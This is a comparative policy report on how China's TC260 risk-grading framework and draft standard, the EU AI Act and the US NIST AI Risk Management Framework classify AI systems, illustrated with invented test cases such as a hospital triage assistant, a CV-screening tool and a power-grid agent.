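The January draft of the guide may need an update before it is final. It refers organisations to Framework 2.0 for identifying risks, so anyone who followed it today would miss the separate headings for agents and robots.

### Grading a hospital triage assistant

A made-up example shows how much the result depends on the assessor. A hospital wants to install software in its emergency department that reads each patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and suggests a red, yellow or green tag. A nurse accepts or changes each suggestion. The department treats 200 patients a day, or 73,000 a year.

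The assessor starts by classifying the software. The setting is clearly healthcare, and the task looks like decision support because the nurse makes the final decision. But if nurses accept 99 out of 100 suggestions without looking at the patient again, the software is in effect making the decision, and the assessor might reasonably treat it as more autonomous. The answer depends on how nurses behave on a busy night, which the assessor can't learn from the software's specifications.

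Next come the five domains. The ratings in the table below are invented, and so is the way they combine into levels.

| Domain | Possible harm | Likelihood and severity | Level | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | Hackers use the assistant to shut down the admissions system | Unlikely, severe | General | Whether the admissions system counts as part of the application |
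| Information | The assistant adds an invented symptom to a patient's notes | Possible, minor | Low | Whether an error does harm if the nurse notices it |
| Physical world | A patient with a heart attack gets a green tag and waits too long | Possible, severe | Relatively serious | How often nurses will catch a mistake |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Nurses lose the ability to assess patients without help | Possible, moderate | General | How many years ahead to look |
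| Ethics | The assistant underrates pain in some groups of patients | Possible, moderate | General | Which groups to compare, and how big a gap is unfair |

Under the strictest-result rule, the application is relatively serious, the third of the five levels, because of its rating in the physical domain. Two assessors can disagree about hackers or invented symptoms without changing the grade, as long as neither goes above the third level, but a disagreement about the delayed heart attack may change it.

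The likelihood of that delay is hard to estimate even with good data. If the assistant wrongly suggests green for one in every 10,000 patients, it will make about seven dangerous suggestions a year. Nurses who catch nine in ten of them will miss 0.73 a year, or roughly three every four years. With the same software, tired nurses who catch only half will miss about 3.7 a year, five times as many.

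The grade also depends on who estimates the likelihood. A hospital may well consider an event unlikely if it happens there less than once a year. But the company that makes the software might sell it to 500 similar hospitals. Nurses who catch nine in ten mistakes would still miss 365 a year across them, an average of one a day, which the company could hardly call unlikely. Since the draft standard is for both developers and operators, the two could reasonably grade the same software differently.

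Severity is no easier to grade. A patient's death is the worst outcome for the patient and the family, but it may fall in the middle of a scale whose top level, "extraordinarily major", has to cover disasters that kill thousands. Officials who rank harm to society above harm to individuals, as the Chinese data standard does, might grade it lower still.

It's also unclear whether an assessor should count the nurse's check. The practice guide places grading before choosing safety measures, which suggests that the grade should reflect the danger without them. But China Briefing advises companies to design human oversight around the level they want to reach, which only makes sense if oversight can lower the grade. Without the nurse, all seven dangerous suggestions each year would reach patients, and the assessor might well choose "major". A final standard that settled this would remove much of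 the disagreement.

Suppose the hospital grades the risk as "relatively serious". If the maturity scale also runs from one to five, the software company and the hospital would each need at least level three under the practice guide. A company at level four would pass, but a hospital at level two would have to train its staff and improve its procedures, or let a more capable organisation run the system. The hospital would also plan a way for staff to take over at once, return to an earlier version or shut the assistant down. TC260 also encourages organisations to arrange unconditional help in advance for victims of serious accidents, because blame is often hard to establish when AI has contributed to an injury.

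The grade could change later. The guide calls for safety tests every year, and again if monitoring detects a small change in risk. After a serious incident, or a marked change in the setting, the level of intelligence or the number of users, the hospital should test whether its safeguards still work. If they don't, it returns to the planning stage and grades the application again. Removing the nurse would surely count as a marked change, even if the software stayed the same.

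### Who is the framework for?

Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for standards bodies, ministries and AI developers in China. The CAC released it during its annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, the week before the UN General Assembly met. China used the UN meetings to present a different document, on international cooperation in using AI. Framework 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards, which suggests that Chinese organisations were the ones using it. Sheehan and Singer think China hopes to set an example to other countries, but they don't see the framework as groundwork for a specific international agreement.

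They also acknowledge some evidence of an international purpose. TC260 published both early versions with an official English translation and said it had written Framework 1.0 to implement the Initiative and build consensus among governments. A few passages in Framework 2.0 call for international cooperation, such as sharing information on new threats. Lin (2025) presented Framework 2.0 to English readers in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, under the headline *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*.

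Framework 3.0, which came out after Sheehan and Singer's commentary, adds evidence for both views. As before, TC260 released it at cybersecurity week in Chinese and English. The official news agency's report, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), links the series to the Initiative. One of the framework's principles calls for countries to coordinate their rules and technical standards, and it names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a place to do so. The day after the release, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun cited Framework 3.0 while answering questions about warnings from the US AI industry, and called for a global governance framework with the UN in the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

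Chinese diplomats find the framework useful, but Guo described its updated list of risks and recommended safeguards, and is not reported to have mentioned the five levels. The levels are used mainly within China, where TC260 has based a practice guide and a draft standard on them. Sheehan and Singer's view therefore still holds for the grading scheme, even if the framework as a whole now has a larger role in diplomacy. Foreign officials can read the framework's grading principles in English, but TC260 wrote the detailed method for choosing a level in Chinese, for organisations that build and run AI in China.

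## How do the EU's AI Act and the US NIST framework rank risk?

Under TC260's draft standard, an assessor judges how probable and how severe each harm would be. The EU's AI Act also defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. In practice, though, a company mostly finds its product's category by working through the Act's lists.

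### The order of decision in the AI Act

The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or AI developed solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An exempt system, such as one that guides missiles, has no risk tier even if it is dangerous. For AI that isn't exempt, the Act applies to companies in China or the United States if people in the EU use their systems' output.

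A company whose AI system is covered works through roughly these questions:

1. Does the Act ban this practice? If so, the company can't sell or use the system for it.
2. Is the system a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or such a product itself, and must an outside body check that product? If so, it is high-risk.
3. Is the system's intended purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses? If so, it is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
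4. Does the system talk to people or generate content? If so, people must be able to find out that AI is involved.
5. If every answer is no, the Act adds almost nothing.

The "provider", meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, answers these questions first, and national authorities can check the answers later. The provider also has limited control over its own category, because it sets the system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a reading of the draft by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says that a disclaimer in the terms of service won't help a company whose marketing invites high-risk uses, and that a company can't avoid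 the high-risk category by splitting one sensitive decision among several small models.

A customer can also change a system's risk category under the AI Act by changing what the system is used for. A school that turns a general writing assistant into a tool for marking exams becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes over the provider's duties. The original company must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

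### Banned practices

Most of the bans have applied since February 2025. Besides social scoring, they cover practices such as inferring people's emotions at work or school, in most cases, and building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

Lawmakers extended the list in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. From 2 December, the ban will include AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It will cover any app made for this purpose. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it will also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such images without significant technical changes, and if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

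The same generator with effective filters is lawful and mainly has to mark its pictures as artificial. Safeguards can move a product from the top category to one near the bottom. TC260's drafts are unclear on whether safeguards should affect a grade at all.

### Two routes to high risk

The first route to high-risk status is based on older product-safety law. Suppose a lift contains two AI systems, one that stops the doors from closing on people and one that predicts which floor passengers will call from. The door system has a safety function, so it is high-risk if the lift needs an outside check. The prediction system only saves people time, and under the Omnibus, AI used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The prediction system would therefore be high-risk if a fault in it could move the lift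 while someone was stepping out.

Lawmakers also removed industrial machinery from this route. The Commission must instead add comparable requirements for AI to the machinery law, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. They may cover AI in factory robots, for example.

The second route is the list in Annex III of the Act, which names particular uses in eight fields: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and democratic processes. The Commission can amend the list without a new law unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects.

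A listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for an assessment. Software that converts job applications into one file format would probably qualify. Profiling people always rules out the exemption, so software that scores the applicants would not qualify.

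Here the company must judge the risk itself, and it has an interest in finding little. As a partial check, the Act requires the company to document its reasoning before the product goes on sale and to register the system in an EU database. Authorities can also ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the requirement.

The lists haven't always made a system's risk level clear. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites an early study of more than 100 AI systems by the appliedAI Institute, which classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk but couldn't classify the other 40 percent. The study predates the Commission's draft guidelines, so the unclear share may be smaller now, but it suggests that checking a product against a list can take nearly as much judgement as grading it.

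All high-risk systems face broadly the same set of duties. The provider must manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure against attack. It must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents, including deaths. Some users have duties too. For instance, public bodies, and companies that score people's credit, must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The Act has no "very high" level, so a program that marks school exams and one that assesses asylum claims are both labelled high-risk, even though a mistake in the second could be fatal.

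The provider must also show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own system. Only biometric systems on that list can currently need an outside assessor. Regulated products go through the checks in their own product laws. The EU's "high-risk" label therefore doesn't generally mean that an official has examined and approved the system.

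### Disclosure and everything else

The transparency duties overlap with the high-risk category. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and it must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. Someone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is AI-generated. Companies whose systems generate text, pictures, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. The Commission adopted final guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply.

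Officials often describe the remaining systems as "minimal risk". European Office of Cyprus' *European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* puts spam filters and recommender systems in this group and says they face no obligations. This is nearly right, but every company that provides AI or uses it professionally must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which no longer requires any guaranteed level of knowledge. A "minimal risk" product can also face strict rules under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

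### A separate track for general-purpose models

A language model might end up in a spam filter, a tutoring app and a police database, so it can't be classified by a single intended purpose. EU lawmakers therefore wrote separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers must, among other things, document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models have some exemptions. Stricter duties apply to "general-purpose models with systemic risk".

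A model joins that group if it has "high-impact capabilities". European Commission's *Article 51* gives the legal text, under which the law presumes such capabilities when the computation used for training exceeds 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Engineers often estimate the total with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and *D* the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same data needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above it. The count is cumulative, so another 4 × 10²⁴ operations of later training would put the smaller model over the threshold too.

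A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the argument must be based on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission must argue for an exception, based on the model's capabilities or impact.

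According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this category covers models that are among the most advanced at the time or have an equivalent impact, and the models in it may change as the technology progresses and society adapts. The category therefore also differs from a grade of danger, since a model could in principle leave it because newer ones had overtaken it, even if criminals could do as much damage with it as before. The Commission can move the threshold for the same reason.

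Providers in the group must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, under which companies define their own risk tiers, describes one way to comply. China's binding AI rules have no comparable trigger.

### Dates and enforcement after the Omnibus

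Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties mainly because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained that Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed their August 2025 deadline. The table combines the new dates, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), with the older ones that still apply.

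| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| **2 February 2025** | Most bans, and the duty on staff knowledge of AI |
| **2 August 2025** | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| **2 August 2026** | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| **2 December 2026** | The new ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of output for generators already on the market before August 2026 |
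| **2 August 2027** | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| **2 December 2027** | High-risk duties for listed uses |
| **2 August 2028** | High-risk duties for regulated products |
| **2 August 2030** | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

As of October 2026, the AI Act's bans, transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the requirements for high-risk systems, the tier with the longest list of duties, are not. A company can therefore correctly call its product high-risk without yet having to meet those requirements.

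Some products will avoid those requirements for longer. A private company that puts a CV-sorting system on the market in November 2027 can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Two similar programs, both classed as high-risk, could therefore be on sale in 2028, one with all the required safeguards and the other with none.

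*Article 113* of the AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, started the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 but delayed the fines by a year. The Commission can now fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test a model and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it.

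Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office also supervises many of the products that companies build on their own models. For example, it supervises both the model and the chatbot when one company makes both, but a national authority normally supervises a start-up that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model. The AI Office also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and AI provided by the police.

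Within its area, the AI Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and order access to an AI system. If the company won't cooperate, the office can penalize it up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

### NIST's four functions

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An American housing association, for example, could apply them to a chatbot that sorts tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine.

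The association's board **governs** the risk by deciding who is responsible for the chatbot, who can switch it off and how much risk the association will accept. Governing continues through the other three functions. Staff **map** the risk by describing the setting: tenants may write in several languages, some will report a gas leak as "a funny smell", and a missed leak could kill a family. The association might abandon the plan after mapping the risk.

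To **measure** the risk, the team tests the chatbot, perhaps with 100 invented messages about urgent problems, and finds that it files two as routine. Dhiman lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the framework, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, so the team should also check whether the chatbot misses more leaks when tenants write in Spanish. To **manage** the risk, the association decides whether to improve the chatbot, have a person read every message about smells, accept the risk or drop the project. After launch, the association keeps watching for new problems and repeats the earlier work when something changes.

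NIST leaves risk tolerance to the framework's users, so the framework has no rule for rating two missed emergencies in 100 as "medium" or "high" risk. One association might reject the chatbot, while another might accept it because its overworked staff currently miss five in 100.

This flexibility suits a guide that has to work for hospitals, banks and toy makers, but it keeps outsiders from comparing the results. If two companies each report one "high" AI risk, a regulator can see what each company is most worried about but can't tell which risk is greater.

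### Twelve risks without a ranking

The Generative AI Profile, a companion document that NIST published in July 2024, takes the same approach. It names twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and it suggests more than 200 actions, by Dhiman's count, grouped under the four functions.

NIST listed the twelve risks alphabetically, not by severity. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons comes first because NIST abbreviates it as "CBRN". "Confabulation", or confidently stated falsehoods, comes second, though it includes errors as minor as a wrong opening time for a museum. Other entries cover data privacy, environmental impacts, harmful bias, information integrity, information security and intellectual property.

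The profile lists actions a company can take against each risk. For weapons, the company can test whether its model gives dangerous help and restrict what users may ask. But NIST doesn't set a test score at which the company should withhold the model, so the company has to choose one itself. Its choice may be stricter or much looser than any government's rule.

NIST's current revision of the main framework could also affect the profile. Three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) are close to the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove. NIST may narrow or reword them if it applies the same instruction to the profile. Outside groups have proposed a new profile for AI agents. Neither change would by itself give the framework official risk levels.

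### American scales with levels

The US government does use fixed levels elsewhere, and NIST wrote the best-known set. Under a standard called FIPS 199, published in 2004, federal agencies rate their information systems as low, moderate or high impact. An agency asks how bad it would be if someone exposed the information (a loss of confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one and high a "severe or catastrophic" one. For the system as a whole, a companion standard takes the highest of the three ratings:

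*Impact* = max(*confidentiality*, *integrity*, *availability*)

A public website with flood warnings holds no secrets, so its confidentiality rating is low. But if an attacker changed the warnings or took the site offline during a storm, people could die, so its integrity and availability ratings, and its overall rating, would be high. The agency must then choose its security controls from a stricter starting set.

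The method resembles two Chinese ones. TC260's draft for AI applications also uses the strictest result, and the Chinese data standard also grades the harm from a breach regardless of how likely the breach is. But FIPS 199 is for information security and may not cover dangers particular to AI. A program that unfairly refuses benefits to disabled people might be secure, and an agency could rate it moderate without noticing the unfairness.

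In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact AI", meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It lists uses that agencies should presume are high-impact. Agencies had a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI, such as testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

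This is the closest American counterpart to the EU's high-risk category, because it combines a definition, a list of cases presumed to meet it, and binding duties. But it has only one special level, and it binds federal agencies rather than companies. The memorandum's rules would apply to a federal agency that used AI to decide on benefits, but not to a private employer that used the same model to choose staff.

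Al-Maamari notes that the United States has no unified classification of AI risk, and that the Food and Drug Administration classifies medical devices that use AI by their implications for patient safety, while a separate agency oversees self-driving cars. State laws add further differences.

### Is there a Western risk pyramid?

A pyramid is a fairly accurate picture of the EU's stated aim. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* defines the Act's approach as stricter rules where the risk of harm to society is higher, and Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, presents four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. The pyramid is a useful first guide for a company selling one product with one purpose.

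The AI Act's risk pyramid is misleading when people treat its levels as steps on a single scale. A chatbot that conducts interviews belongs to two levels at once, an image generator can drop from the top level to near the bottom when its maker adds filters, and a missile is outside the pyramid.

NIST's framework has no official risk levels. FIPS 199 and the high-impact category do set levels, but only for the federal government's own systems.

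The term "Western risk pyramid" therefore describes the EU's AI Act imperfectly and hardly applies to the NIST framework, the main American guide. It also obscures what China's draft standard has in common with both. The draft is closer to the AI Act in having official levels that are meant to be the same for everyone, and closer to the NIST framework in having assessors estimate probability and severity.

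## Would the same AI system be ranked alike under all three?

The three schemes rank different things, so a company that sells one AI product in China, the EU and the US has to assess it separately in each. China has two columns in the table below because its binding rules and TC260's draft standard use different tests.

| | China: binding rules | China: draft standard | EU: AI Act | US: NIST AI RMF |
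|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What is ranked** | Mostly services for the public | AI applications | AI systems by intended purpose; general-purpose models separately | Any AI system an organisation chooses to assess |
| **Who decides** | The provider files; the authorities check | The developer or operator | The provider, subject to checks by authorities; the Commission can designate models | The organisation itself |
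| **When** | Around launch, and again after certain changes | At assessment, and again when the application or its use changes | Before sale; for models, within two weeks of crossing the threshold | Throughout the system's life |
| **Criteria** | Mainly influence on public opinion; emotional interaction for companion services | Probability and severity; the strictest result decides | Lists of practices, products and uses; capabilities for models | Probability and magnitude of harm, against the organisation's own tolerance |
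| **Legal effect** | Binding | None yet; probably a recommended standard | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Voluntary |
| **Top level** | No general top level; filing and a security assessment are the usual extra duties | "Extraordinarily major", with no known ban | Prohibited | No official top level; advice to stop if the risk is unacceptable |

None of these schemes ranks organisations themselves, although TC260's draft practice guide would match an organisation's maturity to the grade of the application it runs.

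### Five test cases

The five systems in the next table are invented, and no regulator has graded them. An asterisk marks a result that goes beyond the plain words of a rule, because the rule is vague or the grade depends on an estimate of harm. The table has no column for NIST's framework because it would not give any of the five an official level.

| System | China: binding rules | China: draft standard | EU: AI Act |
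|---|---|---|---|
| **CV-screening tool** | No public-opinion filing*; duties under privacy law | General or relatively serious* | High-risk (Annex III, point 4) |
| **News chatbot** | Filing and security assessment (2023 measures, Article 17) | Relatively serious or major* | Disclosure duties (Article 50) |
| **Companion chatbot** | Safety assessment at launch (2026 measures on human-like services) | Relatively serious or major* | Disclosure duties (Article 50) |
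| **Power-grid agent** | No public-opinion filing*; expert ethics review* | Major or extraordinarily major* | High-risk (Annex III, point 2)* |
| **Open-weight frontier model** | No clear duty until someone offers a service* | No grade* | Systemic-risk duties (Articles 51 and 55) |

### CV screening and news summaries

European lawmakers pay close attention to individual rights, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) pays close attention to public opinion. So a CV-screening tool would probably rank high in the EU and low in China, and a news chatbot would probably rank low in the EU and high in China.

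Suppose the CV tool scores every applicant out of 100, and a large employer interviews the top tenth. In the EU, the tool is high-risk because Annex III lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and it can't use the exemption in Article 6(3) because it profiles applicants. In ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN expects most providers to get Article 6(3) wrong and says the profiling rule matters enormously for HR software. Having a recruiter make the final choice probably wouldn't change the tool's status, since it would still evaluate the candidates. The Commission's draft guidelines discuss the role of human involvement, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines*, so the final version may clarify this.

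In China, the same tool doesn't publish content or mobilise people, so it almost certainly fails the public-opinion test and ranks low under the country's AI rules. The employer still has duties under the Personal Information Protection Law. Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If a decision has a major effect on an applicant's interests, the applicant can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. Article 55 also requires the employer to assess the effect on personal information beforehand.

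TC260's draft could also put the tool above the lowest level, because ethics is one of its five domains. If a job platform runs the tool on 2 million applicants a year and it wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, 20,000 people lose a fair chance. An assessor who looks at that total might choose "relatively serious". Another might choose "general", especially if they follow the Chinese data standard in giving harm to individuals less weight than harm to social order.

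The news chatbot summarises current events for 5 million people. It clearly meets China's public-opinion test, so Article 17 of the generative AI measures requires a filing and a security assessment. Article 13 of the 2022 recommendation rules also requires a news service to have a state licence and bars it from spreading news from outlets the state has not approved.

The technical standard for generative services gives an idea of what the assessment is for. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft and final versions. In its introduction to the draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET noted some cybersecurity measures but concluded that the main purpose was to prevent content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography, defamation and criticism of its monopoly on power. CSET later questioned how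 far regulators could enforce the stricter parts of the final version, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

Summarizing news isn't among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so a European provider of a news-summary chatbot mainly has disclosure duties. The chatbot would become high-risk if the provider intended it to influence how people vote, because Annex III lists that use.

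The expected reversal therefore appears in the binding rules, but it is weaker in TC260's draft, where both systems could be graded "relatively serious". Under the EU's timetable, the chatbot's provider has had disclosure duties since August 2026, while the seller of the CV tool doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. For another 14 months, the seller will have fewer duties under the AI Act than the chatbot's provider, even though the CV tool is in the higher EU category.

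### A companion chatbot

The companion app simulates a romantic partner by text and is for adults only. Its Chinese provider must assess its safety at launch and needs a reliable way to keep teenagers out. Besides the ban on virtual partners for minors, rules in force since March 2026 forbid generative AI services to push content to minors that may harm their physical or mental health, as Guo and Feng explain.

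In the EU, the app has roughly the same duties as the news chatbot, because Annex III doesn't mention emotional companionship. It would be high-risk if it inferred a user's mood from their voice or face, but not if it used only typed messages, because the Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data. Article 5 would ban the app if it exploited a user's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

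China thus imposes the heavier duties here, for a danger that has little to do with politics. This case does not fit the generalization that Europe protects individuals and China protects public order. Under TC260's draft, emotional dependence probably belongs in the domain of cognition and derivative risks. An assessor could raise the risk's grade to "major" if the app had a realistic chance of worsening a suicidal crisis, but might reserve that grade for harm to many people at once.

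### An agent that runs a power grid

The grid agent decides every five minutes how much electricity each power station should produce and sends the instructions without human approval. It could black out a province, so it seems like the easiest case for agreement and would probably rank high in both China and the EU.

An assessor using TC260's draft would probably choose one of the top two levels on severity alone. Probability is harder to judge. The agent sends 288 instructions a day, or 105,120 a year. If one in a million is dangerous, the agent would send a dangerous instruction about once every nine or ten years, which some assessors would call unlikely.

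Levy and Perl point out that China's rules, the AI Act and the NIST framework all leave "acceptable risk" without a number. Aviation engineers, by contrast, allow a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. At 12 instructions an hour, the agent's rate of dangerous instructions would be 12,000 times that limit. The comparison is rough, since grid operators could catch some dangerous instructions before they caused a blackout, but it shows how much an assessor's idea of "unlikely" can matter.

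The agent is a much weaker test of China's binding rules, because it doesn't address the public and so the CAC's filing duties wouldn't apply. Its developer would probably need an expert ethics review, because the trial measures of 2026 cover highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety risks. Framework 3.0 offers more specific but non-binding advice. TC260 lists misunderstood intentions and hijacked goals among the risks of agents, and an appendix calls for human approval of high-risk operations, according to the OhmyNews commentary. An agent that controls a grid without human approval would go against that advice.

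In the EU, the result depends on whether the agent is a "safety component" in the supply of electricity, the term used in Annex III. An agent that cuts off some customers to stop a blackout from spreading clearly has a safety function. An agent that picks the cheapest power stations is there for efficiency, and under the Omnibus it counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. A long winter blackout surely would, so this agent is probably high-risk.

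However, if the grid couldn't run without the agent, a company could argue that the agent is too essential to be a safety component. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". A regulator would have good reason to reject this argument, since it would exempt AI from the high-risk duties for being indispensable. Still, the EU result is less certain for the grid agent than for the CV tool.

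The second expectation therefore holds for China's draft and probably for the EU, but not for the main trigger in China's binding rules. The grid agent and the CV tool would both fall into the EU's single high-risk category, while TC260's scale could place them two or three levels apart.

### Open weights without an application

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times the EU's threshold. Anyone can download, run and modify the model because the developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training.

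Under Article 51, the EU can normally rank the model as a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the day of release. The Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover this category, so the developer must test the model and reduce systemic risks even if nobody has built anything with it yet.

An assessor using TC260's draft would be unable to complete the first step, which requires an application's setting and task. The downloaded files have capabilities but no setting, since they could be used in a school, in a bank or by a criminal.

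The assessor could instead grade the model by its most dangerous plausible use. Under the strictest-result rule, almost every frontier model would then reach the top level, and the grade would no longer separate a carefully tested model from one developed recklessly. Grading each application separately would keep those distinctions, but it would miss criminal uses, because criminals won't complete self-assessments. It would also leave out the decision to publish the weights, which the developer can't undo.

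China's binding rules have a similar gap. The generative AI measures apply to services for the public in China, including those offered through an API. Posting a model for download may not count as a service, but the same developer would have to file a public chatbot based on that model with regulators.

In Framework 3.0, TC260 warns that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer can't repair every copy. But two of the framework's three grading criteria, setting and scale, are unknown when the model is released. According to 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC data and technology centre, told state television that there is still a lack of regular professional testing for back doors in open-source components and for the strength of safeguards.

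One Chinese company has written grades of its own. DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models, released a summary of its policy on systemic risk in December 2025. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, it has three levels:

- **L1:** The model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish the weights.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is below the global frontier. DeepSeek must check it against its "red lines", reduce the risks strictly and give explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without safeguards and consider releasing it in stages.
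- **L3:** The model is at or beyond the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish the weights unless it can show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and its red lines.

These levels rank the model itself and attach a consequence to publishing it, which TC260's draft can't do. Their weakness is that they compare a model with its rivals. If another company published a stronger open-weight model, an L2 model could drop to L1 without becoming any less useful to an attacker. DeepSeek also judges the safety margin itself and keeps the record internally, so outsiders can't easily check its decision to release a model.

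### The same systems under NIST's method

NIST's method would produce five assessments with no common result, because each organization would assess the system it uses against its own tolerance for risk. For example, the employer would assess the CV tool, and the grid operator would assess the agent.

NIST does advise organisations to treat risks of serious injury or death as the most urgent, which would prioritise the grid agent and, if suicide is a realistic danger, the companion app. Its profile for generative AI also helps companies identify risks, though identifying them doesn't settle whether to launch. The obvious risks in the profile are made-up facts for the news chatbot and weapons assistance for the open-weight model. Under "human-AI configuration", the profile also includes emotional entanglement, which describes the companion app's main danger well.

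Common tests would make the results easier to compare, but NIST is giving companies more freedom to design their own. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's objectives instead of using the same tests for everyone. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026.

The CV tool's US ranking is clearer if a federal agency uses it to choose staff, because the agency would probably have to treat it as high-impact AI under the White House memorandum.

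### What comparative studies found

Published comparisons mostly study laws and policies rather than classify the same product under each scheme. Al-Maamari combined policy analysis and thematic analysis with case studies on medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, financial technology and facial recognition. He found the EU's approach the most structured and the American one flexible but fragmented. He concluded that China's central directives allow fast, large-scale implementation but limit transparency and outside oversight. His method is better suited to comparing institutions than to comparing how each scheme would rank a system, and he warns that translations of Chinese documents can lose legal nuance. He cites only one count of individual systems, from the appliedAI Institute, and it covers only the EU's categories.

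For the dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) coded documents from 2017 to 2024 along six dimensions, including risk management, and counted how often each subject came up. Binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the Chinese mentions of regulatory approaches, while Du describes the American model as voluntary and market-driven. These counts show what officials write about, but not which risk tier a CV tool belongs in. The documents also predate TC260's five levels.

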